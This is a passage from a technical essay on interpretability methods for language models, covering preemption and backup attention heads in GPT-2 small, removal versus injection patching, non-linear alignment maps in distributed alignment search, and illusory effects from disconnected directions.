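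Mueller writes that simple ablation would find the main cause under preemption and miss only the backup. This is true only if the backup is incomplete, a condition he does not state. If 1 replaces 0.6 in the formula, ablating a does not change the output either. The formula becomes a + b(1 − a), which has the same value as min(1, a + b) for every on-off setting of the two features, so no experiment that only switches features on and off and reads the output can distinguish a perfect backup from a simultaneous cause.

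### The hiker and the boulder

In another of Hall's examples, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder. But the survival doesn't depend on the boulder, because without it the hiker would have been in no danger. Dependence therefore isn't transitive, so the last event in a chain need not depend on the first.

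A feature can affect the output by two routes that cancel. An experimenter who ablates it will then see no change in the output, and may leave the feature out of the explanation even though a later, important feature may depend on it.

According to Mueller, the philosopher and computer scientist Joseph Halpern worked out when a chain of dependence from A to B to C means that C depends on A. This holds, for example, if A can bring about every value of B and every path from A to C runs through B. Mueller thinks neither condition is likely to hold for single neurons, attention heads or dictionary entries, since many of them act on B at once and many paths to C bypass B. Every path does run through the whole internal state after a layer, but that state is too large to interpret as one item.

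Mueller's case study concerns how Pythia-70m continues a numbered list with the next number. Earlier work had mapped the dictionary entries responsible, and one of them, in the attention output of layer 3, seemed to track succession in general. This entry had no inputs on the map, because the method kept only entries that affected the model's prediction. Mueller reran the method, measuring effects on the succession entry's activation instead. He found a chain from entries for particular numbers, through entries for numbers in any order, to entries for increasing sequences. A parallel chain ran from entries for commas to entries for comma-separated lists of numbers. The new map also suggested that the succession entry responds mainly to numerical succession and is less general than it had seemed.

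Following every local dependency can add entries that may reflect only the texts in the sample, such as the new map's entry for citations in square brackets. A map with every such entry soon becomes unreadable. Mueller recommends keeping some local dependencies if the aim is to predict how a model will generalise. For editing or pruning a model, he thinks it may be enough to keep the parts that affect the output directly.

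### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

Kevin Wang and colleagues found examples of preemption in GPT-2 small when they mapped how it chooses "Mary" over the repeated name "John" in the sentence about the drink. Three attention heads, called name movers, help write the right name to the output. When the researchers ablated all three, the model still mostly preferred the right name, and eight other heads contributed more than before.

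Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much of the name movers' effect these backups hide. The model's margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one, is normally 2.57. Ablating the three name movers lowers it by only 0.28, or 11%. When they ablated the name movers again while holding the eight backup heads at their undisturbed outputs, the margin fell by 0.85, about three times as much. So the test underestimates the effect of the name movers as well as that of their backups.

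Holding the backups fixed made a difference, so at least part of the compensation comes from a change in what the backups do. If they had already been doing enough in the undisturbed run, as with the simultaneous rocks, holding them fixed would have made no difference.

Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from a useless part in any test of single parts in the intact model. In the preemption formula, when a is on, ablating b has no effect, and the slope of y with respect to b is 0.6(1 − 1) = 0, so a gradient doesn't detect b either. To find such backups, they measure every candidate twice, once with the known main parts in place and once without them, and rank candidates by how much their effect grows. In the toy model, the effect of b grows from 0 to 0.6, while a useless feature's effect stays at 0.

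With the three name movers removed, this ranking placed a randomly chosen backup head above a randomly chosen non-backup head 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model scored 67%, and guessing would score 50%. Removing other sets of three heads, chosen to do about as much damage, lowered the score to 40%. The ranking therefore depends on which heads are removed, not just on how much damage their removal does.

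The test takes only about two extra runs per candidate, but the analyst must already know the main parts. It also worked less well beyond this example. In twelve further tests with four groups of heads, the growth in effect correlated positively with independently measured repair in eleven, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### When removal and injection disagree

Mueller is also a co-author of Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, which compares removal and injection for every attention head in GPT-2 small. To remove a head, the experimenters ran the normal prompt and gave the head its value from a prompt in which no name repeats. To inject it, they ran the prompt without the repeated name and gave the head its normal value. The two results are related by

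removal effect = injection effect + interaction,

where the interaction is the extent to which the head's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing. For feature a in the two-rocks model the equation reads 0 = 1 + (−1).

The name mover L9H9 (head 9 in layer 9) comes close to this extreme. Injecting it raises the margin by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Removing it lowers the margin by only 0.294, so an analyst who tested only by removal would have ranked it twelfth.

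Injection also misses some causes. Some heads detect that a name has occurred twice and pass this on to later heads. Injecting one of them has almost no effect, because the heads that use its output are not yet active. All nine heads in this group ranked in the top 26 when tested by removal, but only one did when tested by injection.

How closely the two rankings agree depends on the inputs. The interaction disappears if the later layers respond linearly, and it is small if the two prompts produce similar internal states. For subject-verb agreement, where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings of heads in GPT-2 small had a correlation of 0.996. For the names task the correlation was 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it fell to 0.15. The subject-verb result is reassuring about the manager example, but it covers only whole heads in one model. Single features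 can behave differently. In Pythia-70m, patching the strongest number feature had a much larger effect in one direction than in the other. The two directions amount to removing plural information and adding it.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also found that "backup" covers more than one kind of head. After they ablated the name movers, the effect of the head L10H2 grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as one would expect of a backup, and L11H2 changed from harming the task to helping it. Three other documented backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers. These three look more like ordinary contributors than spares, and their effect is small in a removal test because of other parts of the network.

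### Compensation without a spare part

The wider literature on *self-repair*, the tendency of later parts of a network to offset an ablation, suggests caution in inferring that another part has taken over just because removing one barely changes the model's output.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for self-repair in ordinary text across several families of models. They compared how much a head directly added to the logit of the correct next token with how far that logit fell when they replaced the head's output. If a head adds 0.5 and replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair has made up the other 0.3. They found self-repair for many heads in later layers. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much from token to token that replacing a head's output sometimes improved the prediction.

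They attributed possibly 30% of the repair to normalisation, a fixed step that divides the internal state by a measure of its size. Removing a head tends to shrink the state, so the division gives everything that remains more weight. No untested feature is responsible for this part of the repair.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, challenge the idea of a dormant backup more directly. They studied how four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters judge statements as true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried a little over half of the total effect. The researchers varied the signal in these core neurons by degrees and measured the contribution of later units at each step. They found that it roughly followed a straight line,

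contribution = own + γλ,

where λ is the strength of the core signal (1 in the undisturbed run, 0 when it favours neither answer, −1 when it has its value for the opposite statement), and own and γ are constants for each unit. Take a unit with own = 0.5 and γ = −1. It contributes −0.5 in the undisturbed run, so it works against the right answer. At λ = 0 it contributes +0.5. Nothing has switched on, because the unit responded to the core signal by the same rule all along.

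Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 52 had a reliably negative slope like this one, 16 had a positive slope, and 13 had no reliable slope. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at intermediate strengths fairly well. Ahmad and colleagues call the units with negative slopes counterweights and argue that the apparent repair is an easing of opposition that was always there.

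If they are right, many supposed backups should be easier to find than the theory of preemption suggests. Removing a counterweight from the intact model improves the output, so a single ablation reveals it, and an analyst misses it only by discarding parts that seem to hinder the task. But under the formula, a unit can also look dormant. If own = 1 and γ = −1, its contribution is exactly zero in the undisturbed run and reaches 1 when the core signal is neutral. The evidence also comes mainly from one task, and from units chosen because they promote or suppress words related to truth. On the names task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the same rule, all with negative slopes. This agrees with Gong and colleagues' finding that the backups respond more strongly as more name movers are missing.

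Sometimes a search for backups finds nothing. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers located the circuits that four models use to distinguish animate from inanimate things. They removed each circuit and repeated the search on the rest of the model, but recovered almost none of the behaviour. This is evidence against a compact backup for that concept, though the researchers acknowledge that a backup could still be spread thinly over many connections or show up only with other data.

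### The case that nobody has clearly shown

The evidence on backups concerns preemption or something like it, but Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He added that when several parts of a network promote the same output, their effects usually add up, in which case a single ablation can detect each part's own effect.

The closest candidate since then comes from *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They searched GPT-2 small for important connections between components, once by removal and once by injection. They reasoned that if either of two connections is enough on its own, removal will tend to miss them and injection will find them. They therefore labelled connections found only by injection "OR" connections. Removing one OR connection into a component changed the output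 little, as expected of an OR connection. In the names task, the OR connections into a component came almost exclusively from heads that earlier work had assigned the same function.

This is suggestive, but the OR label comes from the search method. A connection that narrowly makes the list in one search and narrowly misses it in the other would also count as OR, and Chen and colleagues note that lists of unequal size produce misclassifications. A perfect backup would also give the same pattern as a simultaneous cause. Ablating one connection while holding the other at its undisturbed value could separate the two. The output would survive if both had been active together and fail if the ablated connection had been suppressing the other.

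Other evidence is less direct. In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) studied transformers, the type of network behind current language models, that reverse and sort sequences. Ablating a group of early components together did 14 times the damage that the single ablations predicted. This shows joint redundancy, but not in a language model. Ye also describes the functional impact of these components as negligible, so even 14 times the predicted damage may be small. *Representation in large language models* (2025) calls overdetermination ubiquitous in neural networks, but it treats overdetermination and redundancy as the same thing. A network can be redundant, in that it works tolerably well without some of its neurons, even if no two of them would each suffice for the same output.

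No clear demonstration of overdetermination or preemption in a large language model has come to light since Mueller's concession. In 2026 he and his co-authors still wrote only that both "seem likely to be frequent".

### Does it matter if effects come in degrees?

Mueller anticipates the objection that his examples are all-or-nothing, whereas networks are continuous and a partial cause will have a partial effect. He replies that the problem remains in a milder form. For example, y = log₂(1 + a + b) rises more and more slowly but never levels off. With both features on, y is 1.58, and ablating either lowers it by 0.58. Testing one feature at a time now detects both, but their measured effects add up to only 74% of the total. He adds that researchers usually set a threshold and discard everything below it, which makes graded effects all-or-nothing again.

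The objection still has some merit. If most redundancy is partial, single ablations will underrate many features but miss few completely. That would make them more useful for showing that a feature has some effect than for ranking features, because a ranking can be wrong even when no feature scores zero, as L9H9's twelfth place shows.

Mueller argues that the causes missed by one-at-a-time tests may not be random, so missing a few may matter even when the list of candidates is long. If a model encodes some kinds of information more redundantly than others, these tests will keep missing the more redundant kinds, and repeating the tests won't correct the bias. He does not show which kinds these are.

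### Testing both ways, and in groups

Mueller keeps the counterfactual theory and proposes changes to the experiments. He considers several alternative theories, including the idea that a cause passes on a conserved quantity, but concludes that counterfactuals remain the most practical choice for neural networks, where they are easy to test.

He recommends both removing a feature where it is active and injecting it where it is not, and counting it as a cause if either has an effect. Some recent studies routinely test both directions. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026), for instance, amplifies and suppresses each dictionary entry to find out what it does. He also recommends more varied inputs and output measures. Questions about rivers and elections would separate the geographical neuron from the political one, but questions about countries might not, however many are used.

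For causes that appear only in combination, he suggests a greedy search, because testing every combination is impractical. The search builds up a set one part at a time and measures each new part together with those already chosen. It handles preemption well, since b's effect appears once a is in the set. In the two-rocks model, it has no basis for choosing either feature at the first step, because both score zero. A search that discards whatever seems unnecessary is no better, because it drops whichever of the two features it tests first and keeps the other. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of arbitrariness in practice when the circuits they found by removal alone varied more between runs than those they found by removal and injection together.

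Even removal and injection together can fail. Suppose that an output needs any two of three features:

y = 1 if a + b + c ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise.

When all three features are on, removing any one leaves two on, and y stays at 1. When all three are off, injecting any one leaves y at 0. The measured effect is therefore zero in every single-feature test, even though the three features completely determine y.

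If an output requires at least k of n equivalent features to be on, an experimenter who starts with all of them on has to remove n − k + 1 together to see a change, and one who starts with all of them off has to inject k together. In the two-rocks model, k = 1 and n = 2, so removal takes two features and injection takes one. If an output required any five of nine attention heads, no test of fewer than five heads at once would show an effect from either starting point, and GPT-2 small has about 481 million sets of five heads. Nobody has shown that language models contain thresholds of this kind, but a study that has tested only single features, even by both removal and injection, has no evidence against them.

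## What changes when features may be non-linear

Ablating an attention head assumes that the network encodes a feature as the output of one component, and patching a direction assumes that it encodes the feature as a position along a straight line. Tests of several features at once also rely on these assumptions. The definition of causal abstraction requires neither, because it allows any alignment map, so the new coordinates can follow curves of any shape. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what an analyst can still conclude when any map is allowed.

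### Three kinds of map

They compared three kinds of alignment map. An identity map leaves the internal state as it is, so each variable of the algorithm has to correspond to a set of neurons. The researchers built these sets greedily, adding whichever neuron lowered the error most. A linear map rotates or reflects the state, as in the original version of DAS. Their non-linear maps were reversible networks, which are small neural networks that one can also run backwards exactly. A layer of such a network splits the state into two halves, u and w, and computes

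u′ = u + F(w)

w′ = w + G(u′),

where F and G are learned functions. Subtracting G(u′) from w′ recovers w, and subtracting F(w) from u′ then recovers u. F and G can therefore bend the space in complicated ways without making the map irreversible. Adding layers, or widening F and G, makes the map more complex.

Each kind of map corresponds to a hypothesis about how a network encodes information. An identity map fits the hypothesis that individual neurons carry meaningful information. A linear map fits the *linear representation hypothesis*, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces, such as lines and planes, of the space of internal states. An analyst who uses a reversible network doesn't assume any particular shape for the encoding.

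### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem of Sutter and colleagues says that if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it, given five conditions:

1. One can list the possible inputs one after another, even if the list never ends. This holds for text and for digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same internal state at any layer, so no layer loses information about the input.
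3. At every layer and for every possible answer, some internal state makes the rest of the network give that answer outright, without a tie.
4. The network has room for the algorithm. Each variable gets a coordinate of its own, in an order of layers that matches the order of the algorithm's steps, and every layer has at least one coordinate to spare.
5. The network solves the task.

They prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second condition with probability 1 if one ignores rounding. They also sampled 1.28 million inputs to a small trained network, repeated this ten times, and never found two inputs with the same state. The third condition can fail in a language model whose final layer has too few dimensions for every token to be the top prediction, though earlier work suggests that this is rare in practice.

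The theorem covers patching but not interventions that set a coordinate to an arbitrary number.

### A map for an absurd algorithm

The proof builds the required map one layer at a time, and an invented example with a single layer shows how. A model has to choose "is" or "are" after "The manager", "The managers", "The dog" and "The dogs". A sensible algorithm would record whether the noun is plural. An absurd one computes a variable q, which is true if the noun is plural or names an animal, but not both. It then answers "are" if q is true or the noun names an animal, but not both.

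This algorithm gives the right verb every time. For "The dog", q is true and the noun names an animal, so the answer is "is". But if we overwrite q in "The manager" with its value from "The dog", the algorithm predicts that the answer will change to "are", although both nouns are singular.

Suppose the internal state consists of two numbers. The map gives each of the four states a code that differs from the others in both coordinates.

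| Input | Code | q |
|---|---|---|
| "The manager" | (1, 1) | false |
| "The managers" | (2, 2) | true |
| "The dog" | (3, 3) | true |
| "The dogs" | (4, 4) | false |

The first coordinate stands for q and the second is spare. Either coordinate alone identifies the input. The second condition makes this possible because the four states are all different. The first condition extends it to infinite lists of inputs because a single real number can label any item on a list.

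Copying the first coordinate from "The dog" into "The manager" gives (3, 1). None of the four inputs has this code, so the map's builder can still choose which internal state it stands for. The 3 means that q is true and the 1 means that the noun doesn't name an animal, so the algorithm predicts "are". The builder therefore assigns (3, 1) to any unused state from which the later layers produce "are". The third condition guarantees that such a state exists. Since small changes to a state cause only small changes in the output, a whole region around it gives the same answer, so the builder never runs out of states. Doing this for the other eleven mixed codes gives an IIA of 100% over all sixteen ordered pairs of inputs.

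The builder then pairs up the remaining states and codes to make the map invertible everywhere. For an algorithm with several steps, the builder repeats the construction at each layer that holds a variable, and the spare coordinates carry the labels forward.

The builder made the map using network states that lead to known answers, without ever looking at how the network arrives at a verb. A rotation gives the builder much less freedom. Once the rotation is fixed, it determines how each swap mixes two existing states, and the network may or may not respond to that mixture as the algorithm predicts.

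### Every feature has a rival

Sutter and colleagues' theorem has consequences for how features rank, though they don't discuss ranking. If the intervention effect is the share of swaps that change the verb, swapping the noun's number changes the verb in 8 of the 16 ordered pairs (an input paired with itself changes nothing), and swapping q also changes it in 8. By the definition used here, q is a rival of number.

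Another absurd algorithm scores even higher on this measure. It copies the whole input into a variable r, then gives the right verb if r matches the input and the wrong verb if it doesn't. Without a swap, r always matches, so the algorithm solves the task. Any swap between two different inputs creates a mismatch and changes the verb. That happens in 12 of the 16 swaps, the most possible for any feature, because the other four swap an input with itself. The theorem guarantees a map for this algorithm too.

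If the candidate class includes every invertible map, then for any feature f the analyst reports, some untested feature g has E(g) ≥ E(f). This is true of every network that meets the five conditions, so it does not distinguish one such network from another.

With no limit on maps, experiments cannot exclude rival features, but a rival's success is also not evidence that the model uses it. A test supports a hypothesis only if the hypothesis makes passing more likely, and some map gives a rival q a perfect score whether or not the model uses q. The same is true of the reported feature if the analyst found it with an unrestricted map.

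The theorem excludes any algorithm that gives wrong answers in undisturbed runs, so a rival has to belong to an algorithm that matches the network's behaviour. As q and r show, this is a weak requirement.

### Perfect scores from random networks

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained maps with the DAS procedure and tested them on swaps held back from training.

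Their first task was hierarchical equality. The input is two pairs of objects, with each object described by four numbers, and the right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to over 99% accuracy and tried to align it with three algorithms. The first stores whether each pair matches. The second stores only whether the first pair matches. The third copies the first object and does everything else in one step.

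Where the variables appeared to be stored depended on the type of map used. With linear maps, the two algorithms that store equalities scored much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer reversible network as the map, the difference disappeared, and IIA was close to perfect in every layer. From the linear results alone, an analyst might conclude that the network computes the equalities early and no longer keeps them in usable form by the third layer.

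They then aligned the algorithm that stores both equalities with networks whose weights were still random. The most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing. As the networks trained, progressively simpler maps reached high scores.

The second task was to name who receives something, as in the sentence about Mary, John and the drink. The algorithm's one variable records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("Mary and John … Mary gave a drink to") or ABBA ("Mary and John … John gave a drink to"), and the algorithm answers with B or A accordingly. The models came from the Pythia family and had between 31 and 410 million parameters, but only the two largest, with 160 million and 410 million, learned the task. Non-linear maps also aligned the algorithm with the two smaller models, though less accurately after training than before. In models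 with random weights, the alignment was essentially perfect at every size.

IIA depended heavily on the map when measured on copies of the largest model saved at different points in training. The model began to master the task at about step 3,000. An eight-layer map had near-perfect IIA throughout, including before training began. A four-layer map did almost as well, but its score dipped around step 1,000, and maps with one or two layers reached perfect scores only later. The linear map's score roughly followed the model's performance and came close to perfect only at the end.

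These results go further than the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A random network doesn't solve it, and no alignment map can change that, because translating a state into new coordinates and back without a swap returns the original state. But the map can determine what happens after a swap. Every test case in the equality experiments swapped at least one variable, so the IIA score included no undisturbed runs. A network can therefore fail a task and still score well as an implementation of an algorithm that solves it, so an analyst should always report accuracy on undisturbed runs alongside the IIA, as Sutter and colleagues did.

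### Where the maps failed

The algorithm that copies the first object never worked. Its IIA stayed near 50% with all three kinds of map, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map should exist. (Strictly, the first condition fails here, because the objects are made of real numbers, but a computer stores only finitely many of those.)

To find the reason, the researchers measured the non-linear map's accuracy on the examples it had trained on. Accuracy was at most 55% with the usual 1.28 million training examples, but over 99% with only 1,000. So the map had enough capacity to memorise a thousand swaps but not a million.

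Distances between internal states suggest why the task was so hard. In the third layer, the closest pair of states that agreed on both equalities lay about 0.0003 apart, while the closest pair that disagreed on at least one lay about 0.015 apart, some 45 times as far. The network had kept the identity of the first object, but only as tiny differences between states that it treated almost alike. A map would have to magnify those differences enormously to make them usable. A larger map might do this, so the failure doesn't rule out the first object as a rival, but it does suggest that the rival's effect would come from the map.

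The maps for language models failed differently. In one experiment on the names task, the training and test sentences had no names in common, and the IIA on the test sentences was low. Maps had worked on unseen sentences when the names had appeared in training, so they seem to have learned something tied to particular names. Sutter and colleagues describe the map in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting. The codes in the table above are an example, since they only label individual inputs.

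### Restricting the class to linear maps

The obvious remedy is to limit the class of candidate maps. Sutter and colleagues think linear maps may be advisable if an analyst has reason to believe the network encodes the relevant features linearly. Without such a reason, the analyst has to weigh the map's complexity against its accuracy, and they see no principled way to do so. For example, nobody knows whether a one-layer map with an IIA of 90% is better evidence than an eight-layer map with 100%.

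Researchers who train probes faced the same problem earlier, because a powerful enough probe can learn a property itself instead of finding it in the network. They made three proposals, none of which settled the matter: checking how well the probe learns arbitrary labels, reporting accuracy at several levels of probe complexity, and measuring how concisely the labels can be described using the probe.

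The Pythia results offer some support for linearity, because only the linear map's score followed the model's progress on the task. Sutter and colleagues find this intuitively persuasive but say they can't formalize the argument. The linear map also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so it too may have learned part of the task.

Evidence from other studies is hard to weigh because their methods can find only linear features. In their essay on computational explanation, Geiger and colleagues list work that uses linear maps to locate causal variables in arithmetic, sentiment, factual recall, truthfulness and several other domains. They point out that all of this work assumes linear maps can reveal the causal structure if it exists.

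The clearest example of a non-linear encoding comes from small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained in 2024 to repeat sequences of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes which symbol occurred, and its length encodes the symbol's position, which the researchers compare to the layers of an onion. When a symbol occurs twice, both occurrences lie along the same line, so no rotation can give each position its own coordinates. Later work challenged early evidence that a model trained on the board game Othello encodes the board non-linearly. White and colleagues found in 2021 that a non-linear probe recovers the syntactic structure of sentences better than a linear one, though this evidence does not come from an intervention.

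Whether two further examples, the ring of weekdays and a helix along which language models arrange numbers, count as non-linear depends on what "linear" means. Sutter and colleagues count both as evidence against linear encoding. But a ring lies in a plane, and an experimenter can patch the whole plane with an ordinary linear map. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn have argued that linearity concerns whether features add and scale, however many dimensions they occupy. By that definition, rings and helices may be linear features with more than one dimension. Geiger and colleagues seem to take this view, since they write that nobody has yet found a causal variable with a non-linear encoding in a pretrained large language model. A linear class that includes planes and larger subspaces is therefore a reasonable working assumption for such models. But the lack of counterexamples only weakly supports it,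 because most searches could not have found one.

### Curves within blocks

A class can allow some non-linearity. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider models whose coordinates fall into blocks, with one concept per block, so that setting a concept means setting its block to fixed values. They prove that an invertible re-expression preserves this correspondence for every possible set of concepts exactly when it transforms each block separately, in any invertible way, linear or not, and then perhaps rearranges the coordinates. A re-expression that mixes blocks breaks the correspondence for at least one set of concepts, though it may preserve it for others.

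One of their examples has the same structure as the absurd variable q. It starts with one coordinate for "the noun is plural" and another for "the noun names an animal", then replaces the first with q. Before the replacement, making the noun singular means setting the first coordinate to "false", but afterward it means copying the value of the animal coordinate into q. That value depends on the input, so the operation no longer sets a coordinate to a fixed value.

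So an analyst could accept a feature with a curved encoding inside its own block and still reject q, which mixes two blocks. But the analyst has to choose the blocks first. If they choose q and "the noun names an animal", then "the noun is plural" mixes the two blocks, and the theorem gives the same reason to reject it. An analyst can use the theorem to identify which maps are harmless once the blocks are fixed, but needs separate evidence for the choice of blocks.

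### Asking for predictions about new inputs

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it with an old puzzle in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if almost any mapping is allowed, almost any physical object implements any computation. If causes are difference-makers, there is no causal objection to an unrestricted map, because changing q does control the verb as the absurd algorithm predicts. But Geiger and colleagues think q lacks explanatory value. We want to use an explanation to predict what a system will do on untried inputs, after further training, and on tasks that nobody has fully defined.

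They illustrate this with a child who can tell whether two shapes are related in the same way as two faces (both pairs match, or neither does). If the child has a general procedure for comparing relations, the ability should extend to pairs of arrows. If the ability doesn't extend, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represented something narrower. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models would perform on variants of a task, such as judging a price in Turkish lira.

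This reply has to be about learning, since the theorem's map already gives the right result for every possible input, including untried ones. An analyst who trains a map on a few thousand swaps has no such guarantee. The map's success on new inputs depends on whether it has picked up a regularity in the network. Geiger and colleagues also report that the interventions the theorem promises were strikingly hard to learn in practice, but this was true only of the algorithm that copies the first object. For the other algorithms, reversible networks learned maps that worked well on unseen test cases, even in random models.

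For the same reason, an ordinary held-out test set is too easy. The maps passed when the test sentences contained familiar names and failed when the names were new. An analyst therefore has to guess what a map might have memorised and choose test inputs where memorisation wouldn't help. In the verb example, the analyst could train the map on some nouns and test it on others.

Even a demanding generalisation test doesn't eliminate every contrived rival. Suppose the model encodes number along one direction and "the noun names an animal" along another, in the same way for all nouns. A simple non-linear map can then produce q by reversing the number axis whenever the noun names an animal. This map contains no labels for individual nouns, so it should work as well for "The nurses" or "The cat". The test would eliminate r, whose map has to distinguish every input from every other, but not q, which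 would still have the same effect as number.

One can object that q isn't a separate feature here, since every swap of q works by changing the position along the number axis. The objection seems right, but it depends on the analyst's rule for when two features count as different.

### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing about verbs or names, so any feature a method finds in it may be a product of the method. The natural control is to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network and compare the scores. With the eight-layer map, the largest Pythia model scores hardly any better than its untrained copy, so its perfect score after training is no evidence that it learned the variable. The linear map does much better on the trained model than on the early copies, so its score is better evidence that the model learned the variable.

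Linear maps don't always pass this control, however. Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, cite two earlier findings. In 2023 Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues found that DAS could substantially affect a model's output even when the model was randomly initialised or the labels DAS trained on were irrelevant to the task. In response, Arora and colleagues added control tasks to their 2024 comparison of methods on grammatical phenomena. Once they corrected for what DAS could achieve on the controls, it was on average less selective than methods that don't train on the effect they measure, including one that just takes the difference between the average states of two groups of inputs.

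This is less surprising than it sounds, because an untrained transformer still passes information about its input from layer to layer, as the proof about random weights shows. Even a single direction in a state of 768 numbers also has 767 independent settings, and DAS tunes all of them to produce the desired output. Rozner and Shain conclude that linear DAS is both too flexible and not flexible enough, since it finds structure in networks that have none and misses non-linear structure. Allowing a wider range of maps would produce more false findings, while narrowing the range would miss more real structure. Even with linear maps, a direction found in a trained model may not be one that the model uses, which is the next difficulty.

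The control can discredit a reported feature, or a rival, whose score is as high in an untrained network as in a trained one. A large gap between the two scores suggests that training produced something relevant to the feature, but the control can't rule out that a candidate nobody searched for has a larger gap.

Rozner and Shain propose avoiding alignment maps by changing the model's weights instead of its internal state. They train a model briefly on one altered example, such as "A duck quacks" with "glam" in place of "duck", and measure which other sentences the change affects. If the model has a shared representation of "duck" as an animal, the change should spread more to other sentences about the animal than to sentences where "duck" is a verb.

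They tested this on the ending "-er", which turns "teach" into "teacher" but "tall" into "taller". For each of five models, they calculated how well the spread of the changes separated the two uses, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Trained models scored between 0.74 and 0.89, and untrained ones between 0.51 and 0.54. The method needs no assumption about the shape of the encoding, and on this evidence it doesn't find features in networks that lack them. However, it measures whether a model treats two sets of examples alike, not the effect of any feature at a given location, so it can't be used to rank features.

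## Features the model uses and features an intervention creates

An untested feature is a serious rival only if the model uses it. A large intervention effect doesn't establish this, because an intervention puts the model into a state it would not have reached on its own, and the effect may exist only in such states. An analyst also needs to know the feature's *contribution in normal running*, meaning how much the model's ordinary outputs depend on the feature's values without intervention.

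### A full effect from an unused direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network in which the two come apart completely. It takes a number x, sets its three hidden units to (x, 0, x), and computes

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x.

They call the first unit *disconnected* because it varies with the input but does not affect the output. The second is *dormant* because it is always 0, although changing it would change the output. The third carries x to the output.

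Suppose we run the network on x = 1, which gives the state (1, 0, 1), and patch in values from a run on x = 5, which gives (5, 0, 5). Patching the third unit produces the state (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. Suppose we instead patch the direction halfway between the first two axes. The two runs differ along this direction only because they differ in the first unit, but moving along it changes the first and second units equally. The patched state is therefore (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5.

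Patching along the diagonal has an effect comparable to patching the third unit, but it works by converting a difference in the first unit into a change in the second, which never happens in an undisturbed run. Patching the first unit alone does nothing because nothing depends on it, and patching the second alone does nothing because it is 0 in both runs.

Ablating the diagonal doesn't expose the problem. Setting the state's component along it to zero turns (1, 0, 1) into (0.5, −0.5, 1), and the output falls to 0, which wrongly suggests that the network needs this direction. This ablation is the same as patching from a run on x = 0, so it has the same fault. Setting the first two units to zero together leaves the output at 1. An ablation is informative here only if it covers both of the units that the patch combines.

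### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and his co-authors then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about Mary, John and the drink. Heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and the name movers in layers 9 and 10 use that signal to find the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between them, and earlier work had found that it contributes little to the task. It has 3,072 neurons but only 768 outputs, so at least three quarters of the dimensions of its neuron space are disconnected.

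They used DAS to find two directions that should carry the position signal, one among these neurons and one in the internal state after layer 8. They then measured what percentage of the model's margin for the right name each patch removed. If a patch removes more than 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons in layer 8 | Internal state after layer 8 |
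|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at the location | −8% | 123.6% |

(No direction in the internal state is disconnected from everything that follows. For the last column they therefore removed the part that cannot affect where the three name movers attend.)

The direction in the internal state passes both tests. The direction among the neurons loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole layer makes the model slightly more confident in the right name. Overfitting doesn't explain this, since the test sentences had new names, objects and templates. The researchers also found a stronger direction of this kind after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

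They expect such directions to be common. When a signal between two components bypasses a feed-forward layer, the layer's neurons still respond to it, and some of that response will be disconnected. Some other change to the neurons could always produce the signal, so a direction that combines the two will seem to carry it. In GPT-2 XL, they found single directions that made the model give the wrong answer to prompts such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and again the effect disappeared without the disconnected part. This may explain why Peter Hase and colleagues found that researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

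Makelov and colleagues also discuss another explanation for these results. The layer might contain two directions that both carry the position signal but cancel each other, so that patching one has a large effect and patching the whole layer has almost none. They think this is unlikely, partly because the effect persists with random weights, and partly because every layer between two such components would have to contain strong features that cancel almost exactly. Their argument rests on plausibility. Patching the whole layer can't settle the question, because it gives the same result whether a direction is unused or cancelled.

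### The reply from the group behind DAS

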